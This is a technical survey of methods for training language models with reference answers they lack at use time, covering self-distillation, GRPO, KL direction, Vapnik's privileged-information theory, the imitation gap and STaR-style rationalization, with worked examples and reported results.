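# Training language models with reference answers they will not have in use: teacher-student and reflection methods

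## What privileged information is and how it can reach a student

Privileged information is information that is available during training but that the trained model will not have in use. For language models, it is usually an answer key. Large collections of mathematics and programming problems come with correct answers, and often with full solutions, but the people who later question the model have no answers to give it. Training therefore has to use the known answers to improve the model's ability to find answers itself. Interest in how to do this has grown quickly. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) counts more than two hundred works in a single family of methods that dates only from 2026.

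*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which the problem is to find the derivative of f(x) = 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. One prompt contains only the problem. A second prompt adds a worked solution (first f′(x) = 6x + 2, then f′(2) = 6·2 + 2 = 14) and a request that the model understand the solution and then solve the problem in its own way.

The student is the model being trained. It gets the first prompt, and after training it must work from the problem alone. The teacher gets the second prompt, which includes the privileged information, and produces the training signal. A teacher can be a larger model, but in this example it is the same network as the student, given a longer prompt. Some methods use a reviewer, a model that reads the student's attempts along with their scores or the correct answers and writes advice in ordinary language, such as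 "differentiate first, substitute afterwards". In the answer key, the reference answer is 14, and the reference solution is the whole derivation that ends in 14.

### Forms of privileged information

The reference answer is the form of privileged information that contains the least, and how much it reveals about the solution depends on the problem. When the answer to the calculus problem is known to be 14, anyone who knows some calculus can work out the steps that lead to it. The answer reveals less in a problem that *DAPD* (2026) takes from a public training set, which asks for the order of 2³⁰⁰⁹, 3²⁰⁰⁶ and 5¹⁰⁰³. The reference solution rewrites the three numbers as 8¹⁰⁰³, 9¹⁰⁰³ and 5¹⁰⁰³, which makes the order obvious, but a teacher given only the reference answer gets the order without this step. This is why some experiments, including *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning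 Language Models* (2026), compare teachers given the full solution with teachers given only the final answer.

Plans and hints lie in between. For programming problems, *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026) makes a partial solution by deleting all code from a reference response and keeping the first half of the remaining explanation. For agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, the record of a successful run by the student or another model can serve the same purpose. The *Overview of self-distillation and privileged information distillation* lists such records among the common sources of privileged information.

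Privileged information can also be an error message, which exists only after the student has tried the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) show the teacher what a programming environment returns when the student's code fails, such as a division by zero, the line where it happened, and the input that caused it. Nobody needs to have solved the problem beforehand, but the message shows what went wrong in one attempt and may not show what would have been right.

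### Next-token distributions and training on text

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (about 150,000 for Qwen3, a family of open models common in this research). These probabilities form the next-token distribution. The system draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. A complete response, or an agent's complete sequence of actions, is called a rollout.

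A language model's next-token distribution depends on all the text before it, including the prompt, so the model is easy to turn into a teacher. Suppose the student has written "f′(2) =". With only the problem in the prompt, the model might divide its probability between 14 and a few wrong answers caused by arithmetic slips. With the reference solution added to the prompt, the same network should put nearly all the probability on 14 when it reads the same unfinished line.

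Fine-tuning on text, the oldest way of using a solution, takes a problem x and a finished text y and adjusts the model's weights θ so as to lower

$$-\sum_{n} \log p_\theta(y_n \mid x, y_{<n}),$$

where y₍<ₙ₎ is the text before position n. In words, the model becomes more likely to write each token of the given text after the tokens that precede it. The signal is dense, since every token contributes. But somebody else wrote the text, which makes the training off-policy. A student that practises only on correct half-solutions gets no practice in continuing its own flawed ones, and when it works alone one early slip can lead it into text unlike anything in its training. Researchers call this exposure bias. On-policy training uses text that the student itself has just produced.

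*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, includes a fairly clean test of how much the difference matters. The researchers fine-tuned one version of a small model on correct solutions generated by the model before training, and another, the on-policy version, on correct solutions generated by the model as it changed during training. The two did about equally well early on, when the two sources of text were nearly the same, but the on-policy version later did clearly better on both benchmarks.

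### Rewards from an answer key, and GRPO

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the reference answer without showing it to any model. The student generates a rollout, and a program compares its final answer with the reference answer. The rollout gets a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then makes rewarded rollouts more likely.

The standard algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. Earlier practice trained a second large model to estimate how well the student would normally do on a problem, so as to judge whether a given rollout was better or worse than usual. GRPO replaces that estimate with a sample. It draws a group of G rollouts for the same problem (64 in the original work), scores them all, and gives rollout i the advantage

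$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where r is the reward and std the standard deviation. If two of eight rollouts reach 14, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the first kind and lowers it in the second. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, describes the effect as comparing several answers to one question and becoming more like the correct ones. The full algorithm also limits the size of each update and penalises drift away from an earlier copy of the model.

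The formula has two weaknesses. First, all tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so a student that differentiates correctly but then multiplies 6 by 2 wrongly is penalized equally for both steps. Second, if all the rollouts in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from the problem. When Zhao and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model with GRPO, more than half of the batches had reached that state within 100 steps.

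### Forward and reverse KL

A teacher can give the student a target at every token, and for that the training procedure needs a measure of how far apart two next-token distributions are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. With p_T for the teacher's distribution, p_S for the student's and v running over the vocabulary, it comes in two directions:

$$\text{forward KL:}\quad D(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_v p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

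$$\text{reverse KL:}\quad D(p_S \,\|\, p_T) = \sum_v p_S(v)\,\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the teacher's and student's distributions agree, but they penalise different disagreements most heavily. Suppose the teacher gives equal probability to two openings for the derivative problem, one using the power rule and one using the definition of a derivative as a limit (each a single token, for simplicity), and the student picks the power rule 90% of the time. With natural logarithms, forward KL is then 0.51 and reverse KL is 0.37. If the student uses the limit method only 1% of the time, forward KL rises to 1.61 and reverse KL to 0.64. Reverse KL can never pass 0.69 in this example, however rare the second opening becomes, while forward KL has no upper limit. A student that minimises forward KL therefore has to cover everything the teacher might do. One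 that minimises reverse KL can settle on a single likely choice with only a small penalty, but is penalised heavily for text that the teacher would almost never write.

Fine-tuning on text sampled from a teacher is a way of minimizing forward KL, as the *Overview of self-distillation and privileged information distillation* points out. The teacher's distribution is fixed, so the only way to reduce the divergence is to raise the probability that the student gives to the teacher's text. The direction of the KL hardly matters when the student can match the teacher perfectly, but a student that lacks the reference solution often cannot. The performance it loses by trying is called the imitation gap, and it is one reason the direction matters here.

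### Training, selection and test examples

These experiments use three sets of examples. The student learns from the training set, or a reviewer uses it to write advice. The selection set, which many papers call the validation set, is used to choose among candidates, such as versions of a prompt or checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The held-out test set contains examples not used in either of these steps.

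A score that was used to select something overstates the quality of what was selected, because the best of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. Robert and Qader give the example of a small Qwen3 model, for which Zhao and colleagues report 43.9% on AIME25, the 2025 edition of an American mathematics competition. That score comes from the best checkpoint of the run, and the score at the end of training was 41.1%. The difference is less than the value of one of the competition's thirty questions, but picking the best checkpoint can only raise the reported score.

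### Learning using privileged information

The idea predates language models. Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, sketched it in an afterword to one of his books under the name "learning using hidden information". Vapnik and Vashist (2009) developed it in *A new learning paradigm* and changed "hidden" to "privileged". They objected that existing theory gave teachers almost no role, whereas human teachers add explanations, comments and comparisons to their examples.

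Ordinary supervised learning starts from pairs (x, y), an input and its label. Here the learner gets triplets (x, x\*, y), in which x\* is the teacher's extra information about that example. The goal is still to find a function that predicts y from x with few errors. In one example from *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015), x is a biopsy image, y records whether the tissue is cancerous, and x\* is the pathologist's written report. There may be no time to consult a pathologist during an operation, so the learned rule has to work from the image alone. In another example, x is what doctors know before surgery, y is the outcome, and x\* is the record of complications during and after the operation, which is available only for past patients. Garg (2013) states in *COS 511*, a set of notes from a lecture by Vapnik, that the final classifier is a function of x only.

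The original explanation of how privileged information can help without entering the decision concerns the support vector machine, a method that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. When no boundary separates the training examples cleanly, the method must allow each example some slack, a number for how far it may fall short of the margin or land on the wrong side. It must estimate these slacks as well as the boundary, so there are more unknowns than examples. In learning theory, the excess error with ℓ examples then shrinks roughly like 1/√ℓ, compared with 1/ℓ when the classes separate. For a bound of the same order, Vapnik and Izmailov put the number of examples needed at 100,000 when the classes don't separate and 320 when they do.

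If an oracle supplied the right slacks, the fast rate would return. No real teacher can do that, but a simple function of x\* may predict the slack reasonably well, since a report that speaks of "aggressive proliferation" marks a clear case and a hesitant one marks a doubtful case. Vapnik's method, SVM+, fits the boundary on x and the slack function on x\* together, then discards the slack function. The privileged information thus helps determine how much each example counts in training. The error bound grows with the complexity of the slack functions, so the gain depends on keeping them simple. Vapnik and Izmailov call it a "guess" that a good teacher will choose x\* to do this.

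### Generalized distillation

A second line of work had machines in the teacher's place. In distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, a small network learns to imitate the output probabilities of a large one, so that the small one can run cheaply. Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information*, with Vapnik among the authors, combined the two ideas in a procedure of three steps:

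1. Train a teacher f_t to predict the label y from the privileged information x\*.
2. Run the teacher on each training example and soften its output into probabilities, s = σ(f_t(x\*)/T). Here σ is the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, and T is the temperature.
3. Train a student f_s that sees only x, on the true labels and the teacher's soft labels together, by minimising

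$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(1-\lambda)\,\ell\big(y_i,\sigma(f_s(x_i))\big)+\lambda\,\ell\big(s_i,\sigma(f_s(x_i))\big)\Big].$$

The loss ℓ is cross-entropy, which measures how badly predicted probabilities fit a target. The imitation weight λ ranges from 0, where the teacher has no effect on the student, to 1, where the student is trained only to imitate the teacher.

Temperature (T) controls how much of the teacher's uncertainty shows in the soft labels the student learns from. Suppose the teacher scores one biopsy 4 for cancer and 0 for healthy, and scores a borderline biopsy 1 for cancer and 0 for healthy. Both have the same true label. Their soft labels for cancer are 98% and 73% at T = 1, and 73% and 56% at T = 4. A high temperature moves confident outputs away from 0% and 100%, where the differences between them would be too small to learn from.

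Hinton's distillation is the special case in which x\* is the same as x and the student is the simpler of the two models. In Vapnik's setting, x\* is richer than x and the teacher is the simpler model. Predicting x\* from x and feeding the prediction to the classifier may be harder than the original task. Lopez-Paz and colleagues point out that writing a pathologist's report from an image is probably harder than deciding whether the tissue is cancerous. They find that a teacher helps when it is simple enough to learn quickly from few examples, makes only small errors, and is easier to imitate than the raw labels are to learn from. They assume these learning rates, so the result is a set of conditions to check more than a guarantee. If the teacher is poor, lowering the imitation weight λ returns the student to ordinary learning.

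Reference answers fit this scheme awkwardly because an answer key is the label itself, while a pathologist's report is only evidence about the label. In a plain classification task, a teacher whose x\* was y itself would have nothing to learn. Its soft labels would carry no more information than the true ones, and the third step would be the same as ordinary training on the true labels. Language models avoid this problem because their output is long. Knowing that the answer is 14 does not settle which words should lead up to it, and any help a better-informed teacher can give is in its probabilities for those words.

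### Four routes from the hidden answer to the student

A person or model with access to the reference answer can write out a solution for fine-tuning the language model, which is the student. The answer can also reach the student as a reward, through a grader that checks the student's answer against the reference, or as a hint that is included in the student's prompt during training and later removed. A teacher model with the solution in its prompt can also score the student's own rollout, giving the student a target for every token. On-policy self-distillation, the method of Zhao and colleagues, does this with a copy of the student as the teacher.

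Unlike the other three, written guidance is still present when people use the model. The reviewer's advice stays in the prompt or memory, and the weights do not change. If the reviewer copies "the answer is 14" into its advice, that line stays too. Such answer leakage helps only on the derivative problem, and it is the crudest way for guidance to fit the examples used to score it.

| Route | What the teacher, grader or reviewer sees | What the student receives | What remains in use |
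|---|---|---|---|
| Text to imitate | The problem with its reference answer or reference solution | A written solution to reproduce token by token | New weights |
| Reward or hint | The reference answer, to check a rollout; or the reference solution, to draw a hint from | One number per rollout, or a hint in the training prompt | New weights, without the hint |
| Token-level target | The problem, the privileged information and the student's rollout so far | A next-token distribution at each position of its own rollout | New weights |
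| Written guidance | The student's attempts with scores or reference answers | Instructions or lessons in its prompt or memory | The guidance itself, with the old weights |

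## Why copying a better-informed teacher can fail

A teacher that knows the answer can act in ways that make sense only for someone who knows it. Suppose a prize worth 1 is equally likely to be in either of two drawers, and a player may open only one but can first pay 0.1 to peek. The teacher knows where the prize is, so it opens the correct drawer without peeking and earns 1. The best plan for a player without that knowledge is to peek and then open the correct drawer, which earns 0.9. A student that copies the teacher never learns to peek. The teacher opens each drawer in half of the games, and the student can't see anything that predicts which one, so it learns to guess and earns 0.5 on average.

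More demonstrations would not help, because none of them contains a peek. Each of the teacher's moves is the best one given the information it has, but the student has less information.

### The student learns the average of its teachers

Let x be everything the student can see, which for a language model is the problem and the text so far. Let z be the hidden information and a the next action or token. The teacher's distribution q(a | x, z) depends on both x and z, while the student's distribution p(a | x) can depend only on x. Each value of z therefore has its own teacher distribution, and the student must approximate them all with one distribution. Training with forward KL minimises the mean divergence between the teacher distributions and the student's.

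Call the average teacher

$$\bar q(a\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{z\mid x}\,q(a\mid x,z).$$

Multiplying and dividing by q̄ inside the logarithm splits the loss in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\mid x}\sum_a q(a\mid x,z)\log\frac{q(a\mid x,z)}{p(a\mid x)}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z\mid x}\sum_a q(a\mid x,z)\log\frac{q(a\mid x,z)}{\bar q(a\mid x)}}_{I(a;\,z\,\mid\,x)}+\underbrace{\sum_a \bar q(a\mid x)\log\frac{\bar q(a\mid x)}{p(a\mid x)}}_{D(\bar q\,\|\,p)}$$

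The first term does not contain p, so training cannot change it. The second is zero exactly when p equals q̄. The best student under forward KL is therefore the average of the teachers, each weighted by how probable its z is given what the student sees.

The remaining term is the mutual information between the action and z, given x. It measures how much the teacher's action reveals about the hidden information to someone who already knows x. In the drawer game, the action reveals the drawer completely, so the loss can't fall below ln 2, or about 0.69.

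In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) proved the averaging result for agents that learn by cross-entropy, which differs from forward KL only by a term the student can't affect. In *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the whole decomposition for language models. They also warn that a loss that won't go down shows only that the teacher uses information the student lacks, not that the student needs it. For example, if z only tells the teacher which of two equally good phrasings to use, the mutual information is positive, yet a student that picks a phrasing at random loses no reward.

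### Reverse KL gives a different average

With reverse KL, the mean divergence is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\mid x}\,D(p\,\|\,q_z)=\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)-\sum_a p(a)\,\mathbb{E}_{z\mid x}\log q_z(a),$$

where q_z is the teacher for one value of z. The student that minimises it is the normalised geometric mean of the teachers,

$$p(a)=\frac{\exp\big(\mathbb{E}_{z\mid x}\log q_z(a)\big)}{\sum_b \exp\big(\mathbb{E}_{z\mid x}\log q_z(b)\big)}.$$

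An ordinary average gives an action weight if any probable teacher gives it high probability, whereas a geometric mean reduces the action's weight if any probable teacher almost rules it out. If a teacher rules an action out completely, the logarithm of its probability is negative infinity, so the drawer example needs a slightly unreliable teacher that gives every action some probability.

Suppose the teacher chooses the correct drawer with probability 0.99 and the prize is on the left with probability 0.9. The forward-KL student chooses left with probability 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892. The reverse-KL student gives left a weight of 0.99^0.9 × 0.01^0.1 ≈ 0.625 and right a weight of 0.01^0.9 × 0.99^0.1 ≈ 0.016, which normalize to a probability of about 0.975 for left. The forward-KL student finds the prize 81% of the time and the reverse-KL student 88%, while always choosing left would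 find it 90% of the time. Reverse KL does better here because it exaggerates the more common choice, which helps when the student has to guess. If the prize is equally likely to be in either drawer, both students choose each drawer half the time.

Neither student peeks, because each is an average of the teacher's two versions, and neither version peeks. The students would differ if the teacher sometimes peeked. Suppose the odds are again equal, and the teacher opens the correct drawer 79% of the time, opens the wrong one 1% of the time and peeks 20% of the time. The forward-KL student also peeks 20% of the time, but the reverse-KL student peeks 53% of the time, because peeking is the only action to which both versions of the teacher give substantial probability.

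These differences disappear when the student can match the teacher and also starts close to it, as *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) notes.

### A car and a robot that could recover what the teacher knew

Researchers trained robots and self-driving cars with privileged teachers, often with great success, years before they did the same with language models. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Learning by cheating*, trained a driving agent in CARLA, a city simulator. Their teacher saw an overhead map with the true positions of lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians. The student had only one forward-facing camera, its speed and a navigation command such as "turn left". They wanted to separate learning to act, which the teacher did first using the map, from learning to see, which they left to the student.

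The student completed every test route in an unfamiliar town and unfamiliar weather, on a benchmark that doesn't count collisions as failures. On a stricter benchmark that does, it completed 85% of routes in dense traffic, compared with 67% for the best earlier system. Most of what the map shows is also in the camera image, so the reason the teacher braked or turned was usually visible to the student.

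Although the student could recover the information, it completed only 16% of routes when it just copied the teacher on recorded routes, slightly fewer than the 20% it completed by copying the simulator's autopilot directly. Letting the student drive while the teacher supplied the correct action raised the figure to 64%. Training the student on the teacher's actions for every possible navigation command at each moment gave 96% without the student driving, and combining the two methods gave 100%.

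In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot in simulation using 17 numbers that it would not have in use, describing friction, load, motor strength and terrain. A small network compressed these to eight numbers and passed them to the policy, the rule that chooses the robot's movements. A second network then learned to estimate the eight numbers from the last half-second of the robot's own states and actions, rather than from images. This is possible because a leg moves differently on ice than on concrete when it gets the same command.

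In simulated tests, the robot succeeded nearly as often with estimated values (73.5%) as with the true ones (76.2%). Without the estimator, it succeeded 52.1% of the time. The researchers also trained on-policy, letting the robot walk with its own poor early estimates to avoid exposure bias.

Both experiments also tested students that reconstructed the hidden information, and these performed worse. The robot succeeded 56.5% of the time when it estimated the physical quantities directly. The car completed between 30% and 65% of routes when it first predicted the map and then drove by it. The student needs only the part of the hidden information that changes what the teacher does. The derivation also implies this, because the mutual information concerns the action and does not depend on details of z that never affect it.

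### The imitation gap

Weihs and colleagues, who named the imitation gap, illustrate it with an agent that starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there, but the student sees only nearby cells. A sensible student would pick a direction and turn back if the goal wasn't at that end. The imitating student learns the average of what the teacher does in the two cases, so until it sees an end, it moves left or right with equal probability at every step. If each end is ten steps away and the student can see one step ahead, the sensible plan takes 19 steps on average to reach the goal, and the random walk takes 91.

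In a second example, Poisoned Doors, imitation does worse than doing nothing. One door opens only with a long code, which is the same in every game, and gives a reward of 1. Of the other doors, one chosen at random gives 2 and the rest give −2. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and opens it. With four doors, a student that copies the teacher picks randomly among the three without a code and scores −0.67 per game on average. In the experiments, the best imitation methods scored −0.59, and reinforcement learning alone scored 0 because it never found the code. If reinforcement learning starts from an imitation-trained student, the student also has to unlearn the guessing first.

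Weihs and colleagues propose ADVISOR, which imitates the teacher mainly where the student can reproduce its choices. It trains a second output of the student's network purely by imitation and measures the divergence d between that output and the teacher. The imitation loss then gets weight e^(−αd), where α is a constant, and a reward-based loss gets the rest. In the drawer game, the imitating output stays at fifty-fifty, so d is ln 2, and with α = 4 the imitation loss would get a weight of one sixteenth.

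ADVISOR scored 1 on Poisoned Doors, which is the best possible without knowing the good door. On a navigation task in realistic 3D scenes, it reached the target in 88.2% of trials, against 76.7% for imitation and 79.0% for reinforcement learning. But when the task was to find a type of object, reinforcement learning alone did slightly better, at 31.6% against 29.9% for ADVISOR. The researchers also varied how far the teacher could see in a two-dimensional version of the corridor. The student did much worse when the teacher could see even slightly farther than it could, though the largest differences were not always the most harmful.

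### When the hidden fact comes out along the way

The walking robot learns about the ground by walking on it. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) study which training methods let a student catch up in cases like this, where its own history gradually reveals what only the teacher knew at first.

Their simplest test has five levers, one of which is correct for the whole episode. After each pull, the player gets a sometimes inaccurate signal of whether the lever was correct. The teacher knows the correct lever and nearly always pulls it. A student that learned on-policy, from its own pulls, eventually matched the teacher whenever the signal carried any information. A student that learned off-policy, from records of the teacher, matched it at some noise levels, but at others it picked a lever at random and kept pulling it, so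 that after 2,000 pulls it was still right only one time in five.

The student fails because it treats its own guesses as evidence. In the records, a pull is strong evidence about which lever is correct because the teacher made it, and the student learns to read its own pulls the same way. Suppose the teacher is right 90% of the time and the signal 60% of the time, and the student's first pull is followed by the signal "wrong". The student should lower its probability for that lever from 20% to 14%. If it treats the pull as the teacher's, it instead raises the probability to 86%, and each further pull of the same lever makes it more certain, whatever the signal. Swamy and colleagues call this latching. A language model trained on solutions written with knowledge of the answer could plausibly do the same with its own first guess, though the experiments do not test this.

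In theory, the average gap per step for on-policy imitation is at most εH in the long run, where ε is the error that remains once the history is long and H bounds the cost of recovering from one mistake. The bound for off-policy imitation adds up the errors from the whole episode, including the early ones, and for some problems no better bound is possible. Experiments on simulated running tasks with a hidden target speed match the theory. Access to the last five steps made off-policy students worse, while on-policy students performed well with it.

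The guarantee has conditions that the drawer game does not meet. The history has to reveal the hidden fact, and early mistakes have to be recoverable. The bound also covers only the long-run average, so a student can start badly and still satisfy it. The drawer game ends after one choice, and getting the information carries a penalty that the teacher never incurs. On-policy copying therefore still produces a student that guesses, because the teacher never recommends peeking.

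*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) measures how hard it is to recover the hidden state with a decodability error. This is 1 minus the probability of the most likely hidden state, given everything the student has seen, averaged over the situations it meets. When total reward lies between 0 and 1, the averaged student falls short of its teacher by at most twice the sum of these errors over all steps. With the prize on the left 90% of the time, the error is 0.1 and the bound is 0.2. The forward-KL student's actual shortfall is 0.99 − 0.81, or about 0.18. At equal odds the bound is 1, which is uninformative because the shortfall can't exceed 1 anyway. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) also shows that distillation can fail when the teacher acts very differently in hidden states the student can't tell apart, and gives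 a condition under which it works.

Song and colleagues also compared imitation with ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated walking. Imitation became less competitive as they added random motor noise, which makes the hidden state harder to track. The best-performing teacher is not always the best one to copy, since training the teacher with extra noise sometimes made it a better teacher.

Together, these results suggest that a student can safely imitate a better-informed teacher when it can recover, from what it sees in use, whatever part of the hidden information changes the teacher's actions. The student also has to recover this before it makes a mistake it can't undo, and without taking steps that the teacher would skip.

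### Whether a mathematics student can recover the answer

Mathematics seems to pass this test easily, because the problem determines the answer, as in the derivative example. If every problem comes with exactly one reference solution, the mutual information between the teacher's tokens and that solution, given the problem, is zero by definition, so on this reading there is no gap.

But even when a problem determines its answer, a particular model may be unable to derive it. Many hard problems with different answers then look alike to that model. The averaging argument still applies if x stands for whatever the student can extract from the problem, and the student then averages over solutions to problems it can't tell apart. Unlike the limit set by the position of the prize, this one depends on the model, because a stronger model can extract more from the problem.

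A language model can also do something similar to peeking by writing out more steps or checking a result before relying on it. This uses more tokens, and a teacher with the solution in its prompt has little need to do it. Nguyen and colleagues cite a finding that such teachers can suppress exploratory words where the reasoning is uncertain.

In Proposition 1 of *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) formally state the forward-KL result above for language models, with the next token as the action and a reference solution as the hidden information. They add that the student's entropy, which measures how spread out its distribution is, is at least as large as the teacher's average entropy. In the drawer game, a teacher with zero entropy produces a student with entropy ln 2. The proposition applies to the pure forward-KL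 objective, but practical training usually caps each term of the sum. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a capable student could infer the reference from the problem, so they measured whether their students could.

They cut off a model's attempts at various points and let it continue from there, with and without help. The table shows the percentage of continuations that reached the correct answer, for Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

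| Original attempt | Model | No help | Reference answer only | Reference solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 1.7B | 37 | 61 | 77 |
| Failed | 4B | 50 | 59 | 67 |
| Correct | 1.7B | 95 | 98 | 99 |
| Correct | 4B | 97 | 98 | 99 |

The reference had little effect on the teacher when an attempt was going well but a large effect when the attempt failed, and about 70% of the attempts that standard OPSD trains on never reached a correct answer. The teacher therefore relies on its hidden information most where the student can't reconstruct it.

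The advantage on failed attempts falls from 40 points for the smaller model to 17 for the larger one, which fits the idea that stronger models recover more on their own. But the prompt accounts for part of that drop. Adding an empty space for a reference lowered the larger model's score from 50% to 41% and left the smaller model's at 37%. With that prompt as the baseline, the advantage falls from 40 points to 26.

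Hossain and colleagues then trained only on attempts that reached the correct answer, and gave the teacher another attempt at the same problem instead of the reference solution. Averaged over three competition benchmarks, this beat standard OPSD by 0.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 1.9 at 4 billion and 3.1 at 8 billion. In the smallest model, the student's entropy reached 0.49, compared with 0.70 under standard OPSD, as the proposition predicts. This evidence is suggestive at best, because most scores come from a single training run, the smallest difference is within noise, and the new method also generated many more attempts and chose the shortest correct ones.

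One result fits the criterion less well. As the models grew, the gain from standard OPSD over the untrained model shrank from 3.1 points to 2.0 and then 0.1. The teacher's advantage also shrank, at least between the two smaller sizes. If that advantage only did harm, larger models should have gained more. Imitating a teacher whose reference contains nothing new to the student is safe, but the student learns little from it. The most useful hidden information may therefore be what the student can almost work out for itself.

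A teacher can also learn to avoid actions the student would be unlikely to take. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) trains teacher and student together as one network. The teacher receives a reward for success, minus a penalty of β times its KL divergence from the student. On two tool-use benchmarks, this did better than the usual fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

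The drawer game shows why the penalty could help and why its size matters. Suppose the student initially peeks 20% of the time and otherwise opens either drawer with equal chance. With β = 0.5, the teacher's best compromise between reward and penalty is to peek 26.5% of the time, because the student already peeks some of the time and peeking still earns 0.9. A student that copies this teacher peeks more often, and each repetition raises the rate further. With β = 0.1, the reward outweighs the penalty, so the teacher peeks only 15.5% of the time and the student drifts back towards guessing. Other methods give the hidden answer to a critic, which evaluates the student's actions without supplying any to copy.

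## Worked solutions and explanations written with the answer in view

Fine-tuning needs worked solutions for the model to imitate, but many answer keys contain only final answers. The oldest remedy is to show a model the answer and have it write the missing reasoning. A student then learns to reproduce that reasoning from the problem alone. The model that writes the reasoning acts as a teacher with more information than the student, because it has seen the answer, even when both are the same model.

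### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, built a training loop around this idea for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Each round goes as follows:

1. The model attempts the training problems, with a few worked examples in its prompt to show the format.
2. If the final answer is right, the program keeps the reasoning.
3. If it is wrong, the program adds the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model writes new reasoning. The program keeps this text if it ends in the correct answer.
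4. The program deletes the hint, so the text now follows the bare problem, as if the model had found the solution unaided.
5. The researchers fine-tune the original model on everything kept, and the resulting model starts the next round.

Without the third step, which Zelikman and colleagues call rationalization, the loop eventually stalls because the model trains only on problems it can already solve.

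The step raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. It made little difference on grade-school word problems (10.7% with it, 10.1% without), but there the hints added only 0.5% of the training set. On addition, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round with hints, and the model learned to add numbers of several lengths at once instead of one length after another. These results don't show that hinted reasoning is as good as unaided reasoning, because the version with hints also trained on more problems.

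Some of the reasoning that passed the check was poor. One question asks where Billy might be while he waits for his wife to arrive from France. The model wrote that people wait for flights at an airport, then concluded that the answer was "train station", which matched the key. This version of the model had also seen hints during training and had apparently learned that the hinted answer is always right.

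### Justifying an answer without finding it

The train-station text contradicts itself, which makes it easy to spot. Other bad rationales read well. Take the problem of ordering 2³⁰⁰⁹, 3²⁰⁰⁶ and 5¹⁰⁰³. A good rationale might be:

> The exponents are all multiples of 1003, since 3009 = 3 × 1003 and 2006 = 2 × 1003. So 2³⁰⁰⁹ = 8¹⁰⁰³ and 3²⁰⁰⁶ = 9¹⁰⁰³. The exponents are now equal and 5 < 8 < 9, so 5¹⁰⁰³ < 2³⁰⁰⁹ < 3²⁰⁰⁶.

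A bad one might be:

> The order should be 5¹⁰⁰³ < 2³⁰⁰⁹ < 3²⁰⁰⁶. The first number is below 2³⁰⁰⁹ because its exponent is much smaller. The last is above 2³⁰⁰⁹ because its base is larger. This confirms the order.

Both rationales end in the right order. 5¹⁰⁰³ and 3²⁰⁰⁶ each have a smaller exponent and a larger base than 2³⁰⁰⁹. The bad rationale uses the exponents to rank 2³⁰⁰⁹ above 5¹⁰⁰³, then the bases to rank it below 3²⁰⁰⁶, and only someone who already knows the order can tell which to use. A student model that imitates this rationale learns to write down an order and then pick reasons that fit, which researchers call post-hoc rationalization.

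### What a correct final answer leaves unchecked

STaR keeps any text that ends in the right answer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, measured how much solutions that pass this check can still harm a model trained on them. They had Qwen3-8B solve the same 935 mathematics problems under two prompts. One contained only the problem, and the other added the answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only correct solutions and fine-tuned two copies of the same model, one on each set. The table shows the percentage of test problems each copy then solved.

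| Test | Trained on unaided solutions | Trained on solutions written towards the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (harder competition problems) | 71.7 | 44.4 |

The model scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before any of this training, so training on the unaided solutions did no harm, while training on the others lowered the score substantially. Length does not explain the difference, because the unaided solutions were longer but still gave 95.0% when cut to match. The loss varied widely, from 1 to 30 points across the eight models that Lee and colleagues tested.

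Of the solutions written towards the answer, 47% stated it within the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 27% of the unaided ones. On test problems, where no answer was provided, the student trained on solutions written towards the answer committed early to its eventual answer 49% of the time, compared with 37% for the student trained on unaided solutions. It did so in 74% of its wrong solutions and 45% of its right ones. This looks like latching, in which a student treats its own guess as if it came from a teacher who knew the answer, although hard problems could also cause both early guesses and wrong answers.

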